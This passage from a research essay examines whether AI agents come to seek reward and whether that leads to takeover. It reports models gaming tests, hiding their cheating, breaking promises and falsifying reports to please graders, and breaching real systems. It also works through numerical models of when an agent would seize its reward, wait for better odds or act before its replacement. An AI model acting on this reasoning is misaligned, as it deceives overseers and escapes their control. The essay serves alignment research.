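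Turner replied in his later essay that people use "reward hacking" both for trying to raise the reward number for its own sake and for specification gaming. He had argued only that the first was unlikely, and he considers almost everything researchers have observed to be specification gaming. An assistant that writes the expected answers into its program has shown that it will pass a test without solving the problem, but not that it would choose reward over passing the test.

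One of the clearest cases of cheating comes from METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, to estimate the length of task it completes half the time. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the figures reliable. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent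 software.

The result shows that the model often tried to pass the check instead of doing the task as intended, but not whether it wanted reward or acted from habit. METR was testing a finished model, so cheating couldn't be reinforced with reward. The model may have acted as if it were still in training. It may have wanted to pass tests for their own sake, or its training may have taught it that attacking the test environment works.

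Asking the models hasn't resolved this. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted the action, they often described it as allowed, and UK AISI thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. A study by Thaman, cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), found that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Thaman suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that sincerely thinks a shortcut is part of the task is trying to do the task but has misunderstood it.

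Other models reason openly about how they will be scored. OpenAI examined its o3 model during a stage of reinforcement learning aimed only at improving capabilities. Over part of that training, the model reasoned more and more about how its environment was graded, rewarded or overseen. The increase appeared in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment. OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming" and considers it broadly useful and not harmful in itself.

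A sceptical response, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes how much the published transcripts show. It quotes the researchers' acknowledgements that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same stretch of training and that metagaming may be hard to classify as a final or an instrumental concern. Turner suggests that a model that writes something like "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems reason.

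Later training can also change the behaviour. Readers of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released version of o3 reasoned about reward less than the late training versions did, probably because OpenAI had since given it safety training. When OpenAI gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, reasoning about reward increased again. One reply said it was unclear how much safety training removes the tendency rather than just hiding it. The same reply reported that reviewers had confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool.

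### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, designed a test to distinguish a model that is trying to satisfy its grader from one that is following a fixed habit. Changing the first model's beliefs about what would satisfy the grader should change its behaviour, even on a matter that never affected its reward before.

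The simplest way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. A version of o3 from late in training was asked for an odd number and shown data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and it explicitly set the request aside in its reasoning. But models can recognize such a conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, did so in a similar case and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

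The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. About 4,600 documents described each preference. They described only what people or graders wanted, never how an AI system behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

One pair of preferences concerned list comprehensions and for-loops, two ways of building a list in the programming language Python. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and that users preferred loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

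gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The second party is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

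To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. It was less reliable elsewhere. In three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, as the original model already had.

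The main experiment used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each of four versions and ran them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the grader's influence grew between the earliest and the latest version, regardless of which other party was in conflict with it. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the difference in their influence changed comparatively little. The grader's influence clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, but the results were mixed on the other two.

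The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Difference |
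|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The late version followed the grader in both columns, so neither a fixed habit of finishing tasks nor loyalty to the leadership explains the result. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

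This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model care what its grader thinks, as distinct from what its developers want. It comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. The late version might also have absorbed the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues found neither that explanation nor several others sufficient. Their method doesn't distinguish a final desire for the grader's approval from an instrumental one, or a desire for approval from a desire for the reward signal. A student who writes whatever the examiner likes may have no interest in breaking into the school's records to change the grade, and the experiment gave the model no comparable opportunity to tamper with its reward.

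### Training models to cheat

The same method can help show whether a model that cheats has learned a narrow trick or a general interest in pleasing its grader. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks scored only on whether the program passed its tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much the grader's supposed preference about comprehensions influenced these models.

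| Model | Average gap in the grader's favour before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning that trick alone can't explain why the models became more responsive to the grader's taste. The size of the change differed greatly between the models. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more explicitly. Kimi K2.5 also learned to cheat, but may have acquired more of a habit and less of a general motive. If so, similar training can produce either, as one would expect from Mallen's argument.

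According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, a 2025 Anthropic study found that training a model on overt reward hacking also increased its misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Mallen describes a model from this research that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in ordinary conversation. This pattern fits a mixture of motives better than a single desire for reward.

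Anthropic partly prevented the wider misbehaviour with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. The model is still rewarded for cheating but learns something different. This supports Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on the computations it reinforces. It also counts against the idea that reward naturally teaches models one particular thing, but it doesn't show that no model will learn to pursue reward.

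System cards, the reports developers publish about testing a new model, contain some evidence from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues review several from 2026. Early in training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote guesses about what a grader would check. A tool that reads the network's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

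Anthropic also intervened on that activity in Claude Fable 5. The network represented environments differently depending on whether they were easy or hard to cheat in, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This shows that the model was using its information about the grader, not merely storing it. But a model whose goal is to complete the task could also use that information, since the grader's standards are evidence about what the task is.

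### Reaching for the reward itself

The reward-seizure argument predicts that some agents will go beyond pleasing the grader and take control of it. In a later essay, Turner supports his position by citing an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, that tested for this more directly. The researchers tried to lead a Claude model by stages toward modifying its own reward function, and by Turner's count it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The result is good evidence against a strong and general desire for reward in that model, but weaker evidence about a more capable one, which might see more to gain from tampering or hide it better.

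Højmark and colleagues report that in their tests of reward-seeking, some of the o3 training versions searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples. These versions did not take over the grading process. A model might read the script to get reward, but it could equally do so to pass the task or just to find out what the task required.

Serious misbehaviour can also occur without any sign of a desire for reward. Anthropic investigated four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulations. It found recklessness and biased reasoning but no goals beyond the assigned task, which was to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Retrieving it would have both completed the exercise and earned the score, so the incidents can't show which of these the models wanted.

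Turner has specified what would prove his prediction wrong. In more than 70% of cases, across varied tasks, a system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and to have learned both behaviors from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximize reward. The late version of o3 sided with its grader over the developers often enough to make the first condition look attainable, but this doesn't show that it would choose reward over doing the task.

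## Does the reward argument assume long-term coherent planning?

The reward-seizure argument assumes long-term planning, although this isn't one of Cohen's six numbered assumptions. His essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, includes it in the definition of a "dangerous AI", which must be "planning over the long-term using a learned model of the real world".

Cohen accepts that his argument may not apply to an agent with a short planning horizon. His 2022 article with colleagues discusses five ways to avoid the problem, starting with myopia, which means caring only about the near future. In his essay, he rejects the main safety proposals from OpenAI and DeepMind, except those that amount to building myopic agents or that keep an agent close to imitating humans. He also grants that a chatbot trained on reward may not be particularly dangerous if it is myopic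 and receives its reward immediately.

The condition also affects his risk estimate, because he gives a 3% chance that hardly anyone builds long-term agents carelessly. A reader who expects capable systems to have short horizons could accept all six assumptions and should still raise that figure.

### What a longer horizon adds

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose an agent already controls its reward and receives 1 at every step until something breaks the channel that delivers it. The chance of a break is h per step. Each later reward counts only if the channel has survived that long, so the expected return is

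V = 1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

Suppose the agent could make the channel ten times safer by removing the people who might interfere with it.

| γ | Value if h = 0.001 | Value if h = 0.0001 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 99 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 409 |

With γ at 0.9, the extra safety is worth less than a tenth of one step's reward, so the agent wouldn't give up even one step's reward to get it. With γ at 0.999, the same extra safety is worth 409 steps of reward, which the agent would have to weigh against what it would give up and risk in a takeover.

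A fixed episode length has a similar effect without any discounting. The safer channel adds about 0.04 to the expected total over 10 steps, about 319 over 1,000 steps, and about 5,321 over 10,000 steps.

### Who sets the horizon

A defender can reply that nobody has to explain where an agent's patience comes from, because in reinforcement learning the designer chooses it. In Cohen and colleagues' sealed-room design, for example, the agent adds up rewards only over the m steps of the current episode.

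Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, proved that their short-horizon agent learns to earn reward at least as well as a human mentor while relying on the mentor less and less. With a further assumption, which they examined empirically, it also eventually learns that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward. A designer who wants an agent to manage a company for ten years can choose a long planning horizon instead, and Cohen thinks many people and organizations will want to.

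The generic argument has no equivalent setting, so Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, has to ask why training would leave a system with a goal that extends beyond the period over which it earns reward. He suggests that a system might develop such a goal by itself and perform well enough in early training to keep it. Alternatively, giving the system a long-term goal might be the easiest way for training to improve its scores once it understands how its developers train it, because it would then try to score well in order to gain power later. He estimates a 25% chance that a system somewhat above human level would be performing well in training largely to gain power later. This estimate assumes that the system is coherently goal-directed and understands its situation, and that its training includes long tasks.

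The defender's reply therefore has some force, but it assumes that the trained agent adopts the horizon its designer chose. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, since training on short episodes may not produce a system that thinks only about the short term. If the agent doesn't adopt that horizon, a defender who expects danger from short episodes has to explain how a long-term goal arises, as Carlsmith does.

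Demand for long-term work also doesn't automatically create demand for agents with long horizons. Developers could score each of an agent's decisions immediately, based on how well a judge expects it to turn out. The agent would then help with a ten-year plan while aiming only for a high score on its current decision. Mallen's essay for Redwood Research discusses one such technique, Myopic Oversight with Non-myopic Approval, which adds a judge's approval to the return on each action.

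Cohen argues that an agent trained on people's judgments of long-term value would be no more capable than one trained to imitate a person who stops to weigh the options. People don't know how the agent's most creative plans would turn out, so it would learn to take whatever action a person considers most promising. That seems too pessimistic for tasks where people can recognize an answer they couldn't have produced. Carlsmith gives the examples of a proof that people can check but couldn't find, and a security flaw that is obvious once someone points it out. Cohen's argument is stronger for running a company, where a clever strategy and a disastrous one may look alike for years.

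### Reward-seekers with a deadline

Developers usually train language models on episodes that end, often with a single reward for the whole episode. Carlsmith compares two kinds of system this might produce: reward-seekers, whose goals are limited to the current episode, and schemers, which aim to have power after it ends.

Suppose no AI system could take over, or seize its reward process, for at least six months. A reward-seeker whose episode lasts less than six months has no reason to work towards either, whereas a schemer could start preparing immediately. If the reward-seeker discovered that other systems were planning a takeover, it would even have a reason to report them, provided reporting earned it more reward within the episode.

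A deadline also weakens Cohen's predictions that a capable agent will behave well until it can win and that its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety. An agent can't wait for an opportunity that comes after the last reward it cares about. Mallen adds that such an agent might not mind getting caught once it has collected its reward, so developers would probably see some attempts to tamper before the agent was dangerous.

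Cohen also argued that AI guards would accept an offer of maximal reward forever in exchange for letting a takeover proceed. But a guard whose episode ends tonight gains nothing from reward that arrives next month. The more capable system attempting the takeover would have to offer something that counts towards tonight's score, such as a promise to raise that score retroactively after the takeover.

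Reward-seekers with short episodes should also be more willing than schemers to reveal their abilities. Carlsmith imagines developers asking a system to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. The developers can see whether it succeeded and reward it accordingly, so a reward-seeker has no reason to pretend it can't. A schemer might fail deliberately, accepting a lower score to keep its hacking skills secret.

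Carlsmith expects reward-seekers to be less ambitious in general. He compares maximizing the number of paperclips across all time and space with making between three and five paperclips before 5 p.m. today. An agent with the second goal can probably get more than 99% of what it wants without doing anything destructive. But he notes that even a modest goal can lead an agent to seize resources if it optimizes hard enough. A system trying to be certain it has solved a maths problem could use enormous amounts of computing power to check its answer repeatedly.

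### How long is an episode?

These reassurances depend on where the episode ends, which developers can easily misjudge. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training actively pushes the model to optimize, and warns that this may differ from what developers call an episode. Mallen defines it as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action.

Under Mallen's definition, one conversation can contain two episodes. If a model writes a program and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in it, the writing and the checking are separate episodes. Conversely, if developers give one reward for a project that spanned 50 conversations, all 50 belong to the same episode.

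Mallen thinks a key question for takeover risk is how long the system believes its episode lasts once it has access to something dangerous. A system that earns its reward after building one training environment for another AI probably can't disempower humanity before the reward arrives. If a system instead treats its whole deployment as a single episode, a takeover could be the best way to get a high score. Developers may stop giving rewards after deployment, in which case the system might act as though it were still in training, or do something harder to predict.

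An episode can also become longer by accident. Carlsmith points out that if developers sometimes correct the score in a database after an episode ends, a model could learn to care about preventing anyone from ever editing that score. The model would then have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, even if it earned the score in ten minutes. Such a model closely resembles the agent in Cohen's argument, which wants to protect its reward from humans forever.

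Several systems with short episodes might also cooperate on a takeover that none of them could complete within its own episode. Mallen speculates that they might expect future AI systems to take over and reward them retroactively for helping. He also considers a narrower kind of agent that cares only about the return on its current action. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, every action has the same return, so this agent behaves like an ordinary reward-seeker. It might be safer because a single action can hardly accomplish a takeover. Many actions would have to collude, which is difficult, but Mallen is not very reassured by that difficulty.

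The bounded-episode cases therefore weaken the claim that the reward-seizure argument needs fewer assumptions about goals. An agent that wants reward is dangerous only if it wants reward over a period long enough for a takeover to be worthwhile. This requires that its designers chose a long episode or extended one by mistake, or that the agent learned to care about a longer period than training rewarded.

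### Planning consistently

An agent could care about the distant future and still be too inconsistent to plan for it. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who questions whether artificial agents are well modelled as optimizing goals. This doubt applies to both takeover arguments.

Theorists who expect capable agents to behave this way often appeal to coherence theorems. According to these theorems, an agent whose preferences meet conditions like the four in Clark's argument acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of a single quantity. A common argument for the conditions is that an agent that violates them can be led to lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. If it starts with B, a trader can sell it A, then C, then B again, leaving it with B and $3 less.

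This gives a capable agent a reason to correct some inconsistencies in its preferences, but not necessarily all of them. The agent loses money only if it meets a trader who exploits them and keeps accepting the trades. An agent with incomplete preferences, like the ones Thornley proposes, can also avoid these losses by refusing to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

A perfectly coherent agent needn't want anything dangerous. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximizes a quantity that equals 1 if it makes exactly those twitches and 0 otherwise. The theorems don't constrain which quantity an agent maximizes or how far ahead it looks.

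The reward-seizure argument depends less on these theorems because it already specifies reward as the quantity the system would maximize. Its defenders can argue that training strengthens whatever earns more reward and so gradually removes behaviour that doesn't. Whether this makes a system consistent over long stretches of work is an empirical question.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistently models fail. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and divided its errors into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is

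error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two coding assistants each pass 80 of 100 tests on average. The first fails the same 20 tests every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a one-in-five chance of failing each test, so its error-incoherence is 0.8.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open-weight Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, and several of them on coding tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The same was true between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as consistent or less so, but that trend was noisy.

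In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

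The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary one. An agent that always wants reward but only sometimes finds a way to cheat could produce very different results from one attempt to the next without changing its aim.

Consistent failure also doesn't show that a model has a wrong goal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence would be about 17%, so most of its error would count as bias. But the most likely reason it always failed some tasks is that it couldn't do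 them.

A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't distinguish the researchers' conclusion from other explanations. An obvious alternative is that harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more erratic answers. Comparing attempts at the same question removes much of this problem, but a model may also reason for longer on the attempts where it gets confused.

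Hägele and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for expecting incoherence, because almost none of the possible systems of this general kind optimize a fixed objective. This argument has the same weakness as counting goals in the power-seeking theorem, because developers don't pick systems at random. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that considerable effort could produce an optimizer, and developers are making that effort.

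Their discussion also raises a concern that favours the reward-seizure argument. They divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. They worry that as models improve, the first gap and the variance could shrink towards zero, leaving a faulty objective as the main source of error. Their experiments didn't test this, because the objectives in their tasks had no meaningful faults.

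The amount of inconsistency that would protect humans depends on the agent's plan. A programming agent can often correct a mistake and carry on, but an agent hiding its intention to seize power may be unable to recover from one. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving itself away each day, it would have about a 37% chance of staying hidden for 1,000 days. The risk of exposure would be greater if developers ran many copies. This problem applies to any takeover that requires long concealment, whether the agent wants reward or something else.

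### Long tasks and long-term goals

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since the models that Hägele and colleagues tested. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research, which are also becoming harder to measure. METR has found that its main measure of progress, the time horizon, is growing exponentially with no sign of slowing. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

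METR calculates an AI system's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and fitting a curve that relates those times to the system's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the system will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how far ahead the system plans, and METR explicitly rejects interpreting it as how long an agent can act by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

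The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

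METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as one-hour tasks. Debugging a complicated system can be a much longer task, because each repair reveals a new problem. Success on long tasks is evidence that models don't soon lose track of what they are doing. If uncorrected mistakes occurred at a constant rate, a tenfold increase in the time horizon would require a tenfold reduction in that rate. The real reduction could be quite different, because the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty.

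But a system can plan through hundreds of steps to complete a 16-hour task without caring about anything that happens after it submits the result, including any later reward. Conversely, a much weaker system could want there to be as many paperclips as possible in a thousand years and have no idea how to bring that about.

As AI systems get better at long tasks, they come closer to the capability that both takeover arguments assume. Reward-seekers' horizons could also lengthen, because developers may train systems for long projects by giving a single reward at the end of each one. An agent might finish a 16-hour task within a working day, so an episode consisting of that task would still be far shorter than the six months in Carlsmith's example. Rewarding an agent for the results of a year spent running a business would remove the protection that short episodes provide.

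## How much power would securing reward require?

An agent with a long enough horizon has a reason to protect its reward, but how much power it would need depends on how long it wants that protection to last. Taping a piece of paper to a camera takes almost no power, but keeping it there for a million years, despite engineers, armies and comets, would take far more.

### The claim that more energy always helps

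Cohen claims that the agent could always use more energy to protect its reward. He and Hutter argue in The Conversation that people would therefore have to compete with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". They conclude that if the agent could gain that much power and beat humans in a direct contest, people would have no energy left to live on.

When a host of Hear This Idea suggested that the agent would have to weigh the effort of securing its reward, Cohen replied that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build that intuition into an agent. If the agent could cut its chance of losing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so.

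This reasoning shows the direction of the agent's preference, but not its strength. With the discount factor γ at 0.999, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 1,000. If failure means losing all of it, Cohen's tenfold improvement in safety adds only 0.0009 to the expected total, and the next tenfold improvement adds a tenth of that. An agent would take these gains if it gave up nothing to get them, but not if they required an extra one-in-a-million risk of losing everything.

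So the energy claim can't explain why an agent would start a conflict with humans. It applies once the agent has won, when taking the energy that people use to grow food no longer involves any risk. At that point, a gain of less than a thousandth of one step's reward is enough to make the agent take it, provided the agent has no reason to leave the energy alone.

Cohen also describes how caution might restrain the agent. Once it was almost certain of maximal reward forever, it would become wary of doing things nobody had done before, such as taking apart its own computer. It might avoid some enormous construction projects for the same reason, if building them could damage the camera.

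### What the six assumptions leave out

A commenter on Cohen's essay could see why advanced agents might intervene in their rewards, but not how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. Part of the answer is in the fifth and sixth assumptions, that some plan would probably give the agent secure control and that humans would probably fail to stop it. To conclude that the agent would carry out such a plan, we must also assume that humans are a threat or a rival for resources, that the attempt is worth its risk, and that the agent has no other values that outweigh the gain.

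Tampering can happen without catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research are benign, and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that when a sufficiently capable system pursues a fixed objective about outcomes, the result tends to be catastrophic. Their argument concerns misspecified objectives in general, so it doesn't require an agent that wants reward.

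The agent would have a fairly strong case for treating humans as a threat. Bengio and colleagues point out that its computer needs electricity and replacement parts for as long as it wants reward. Securing them could mean controlling much of society and its economic infrastructure, even if nobody was trying to switch the agent off. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen adds that an agent caught tampering would have to survive an attack with conventional weapons. He thinks this would require taking over strategically important infrastructure, so a well-guarded data centre wouldn't be enough.

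Humans could also be useful to the agent. Bengio and colleagues note that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots are as dexterous and common as people. If everyone who ran the power stations died, the agent would lose its reward. It would do better to manipulate or control those people, which could still be a takeover but would not cause human extinction.

Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment and argues that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. People might be disempowered in this limited way if an agent permanently stopped them from touching its computers and power supply but otherwise left them alone. Whether the agent would still leave people alone after robots had replaced their labour would depend on how much of a threat people still posed and whether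 it wanted their resources.

### When seizing the reward is worth the risk

An illustration with invented numbers shows how an agent might compare a takeover with continuing to work. Suppose that γ is 0.999 and ordinary service pays 0.9 per step. At each step there is also a chance of 0.0001 that the agent permanently loses its reward, perhaps because its developers replace it. With the discounting formula used earlier for a channel that can break, service is worth

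0.9 / (1 − 0.999 × 0.9999) ≈ 818

A successful seizure yields a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 1,000. A failed attempt yields nothing. The agent should therefore attempt a seizure only if its chance of success is above about 82%. If service yielded 0.3 per step, service would be worth about 273, and the threshold would fall to about 27%.

Generous reward therefore makes this agent more cautious, but the effect depends heavily on its horizon. In the next table, only γ and the reward for service vary.

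| γ | Value of service at 0.9 | Value of successful seizure | Chance of success needed at 0.9 | Chance needed at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89 | 100 | 89% | 30% |
| 0.999 | 818 | 1,000 | 82% | 27% |
| 0.9999 | 4,500 | 10,000 | 45% | 15% |
| 0.99999 | 8,182 | 100,000 | 8% | 3% |

The agent in the last row cares about roughly 100,000 steps, and at a risk of one in 10,000 per step it will probably lose its reward long before then. Raising its reward from 0.9 to the maximum of 1 would raise the chance it needs only from about 8% to 9%, while reducing the risk to one in a million per step would raise it to about 82%. A very patient agent would care much more about how secure its reward is than about how large it is.

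The limit on reward matters too. Suppose the agent could write any number into the memory cell and valued that number in full. With γ at 0.999, a seizure that yielded 1,000 per step would be worth a million. If service yielded 0.9 per step, a success chance of less than a tenth of a percent would justify the attempt. A maximum removes this incentive only if it limits what the agent values, not just what developers normally give.

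Cohen's proposal to cap rewards at 0.9 would help developers detect a planned seizure, but it also guarantees that an AI could gain reward from seizing control. Developers could instead give the maximum reward of 1 for all satisfactory work, but they couldn't then reward excellent work more.

The example also assumes that failure gives a reward of 0, which is bad only if the other possible rewards are higher. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyses an idealized agent that knows how its environment works and for which death counts as a reward of 0. Death is the worst possible outcome for this agent if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if they lie between −1 and 0.

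Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example, while leaving shutdown at 0, would make service worth about −91. Successful seizure and shutdown would both be worth 0. The agent would have no reason to prefer a difficult takeover to being shut down, but it would also lose nothing if a takeover failed. Developers who relied on the threat of shutdown would therefore encourage misbehaviour. This result holds for an idealized agent, and a trained neural network might not treat shutdown as a reward of 0.

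### Waiting for better odds

An agent that needs an 82% chance of success and has only 70% may wait. Suppose it expects its chance to rise to 95% after 100 more steps. An immediate attempt is worth 700 and permanent service is worth 818, but serving for 100 steps and then making the attempt is worth about 936. In this case, generous rewards for service delay the attempt but don't prevent it.

An agent that expects to lose its position has the opposite incentive. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI might risk discovery if it knew its developers were about to shut it down or replace it. If the agent in the example expected replacement after 200 steps, service would be worth only about 162, so a 16% chance of success would be enough.

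Its actual chances are much harder to estimate. Cohen's essay cites role-playing experiments from 2002 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI trying to persuade a human operator to give it more access to the world. Two of the three people who played the operator agreed, although they had expected to resist. This shows that people can overestimate their resistance to persuasion, but the sample is tiny and the operators weren't protecting anything real.

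Bengio and colleagues argue that an attacker could have an advantage even if humans had equally advanced AI systems on their side. A rogue system could prepare a contagious virus in secret. Friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but testing and manufacturing it would take months or years. This makes enormous damage plausible, but an agent that depended on human workers could lose its reward in the resulting collapse.

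The calculation uses the agent's own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. A badly overconfident agent might attempt a takeover that a better-informed one would reject. Overconfidence would make failed attempts more likely, and they could still do great harm.

### Agents that value something besides reward

The objection that Thorstad illustrated with the bank robbery does not apply to an agent that wants only reward, but it may apply to one with mixed motives. Suppose the agent also dislikes disempowering humanity as much as losing C steps of full reward. In the original example, with service yielding 0.9, a seizure that was certain to succeed would gain the equivalent of only 182 such steps. Any C above 182 would therefore stop the agent, however easy the takeover was. If service yielded 0.3, C would have to be above 727.

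A longer horizon can outweigh this restraint. With γ at 0.99999 and service at 0.9, a seizure that was certain to succeed would gain about 91,800, so a one-time penalty of 182 would hardly matter. This resembles what Thorstad calls rapid swamping. No amount of reward, however, could outweigh a flat refusal to disempower humans.

Even a slight concern for people could affect what happened after a takeover. Suppose leaving humans enough energy to live raised the agent's chance of losing its reward from one in ten million to one in a million. With γ at 0.999, this would reduce the agent's expected reward by 0.0009 steps' worth. An agent that valued human survival more than that much reward would leave them the energy, though it might already have taken away their control over the future.

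Developers could deliberately try to give the agent a competing value by penalizing it for large effects on the world. Cohen's essay argues that two such proposals would backfire. One, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, rewards an agent for remaining able to reach a safe state, such as the one it started in. Cohen objects that controlling the world would help the agent remain able to reach any state.

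The other proposal, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes, roughly, changes in the agent's power to affect the world quickly. Cohen points out that chance events would change this power too. The agent could avoid the penalty by creating a powerful helper that carried out the agent's plans while keeping the agent's own power steady. Both objections assume a very capable agent. They show that these two measures fail to capture harmful power, but they leave open whether an agent could have a genuine aversion to disempowering people.

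### Systems that are cheap to satisfy

In his Redwood Research essay on the risks from fitness-seeking AIs, Mallen argues that humans could satisfy many reward-seekers with few resources. A satisfied system, in his sense, would not take a substantial risk of losing what it has to get more. In the break-even example, such an agent values its service almost as much as a successful takeover.

Developers could exploit this by giving a system most of the reward it wants for as long as it appears to cooperate. They could also reward it for revealing that it is misaligned. Mallen suggests that if the system otherwise wanted to help, satisfying its desire for reward might even let it concentrate on doing the work well. But he warns that the method could make the system less useful or strengthen any ambitious goals it had. The method would also work less well if developers kept training the system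 on its real work.

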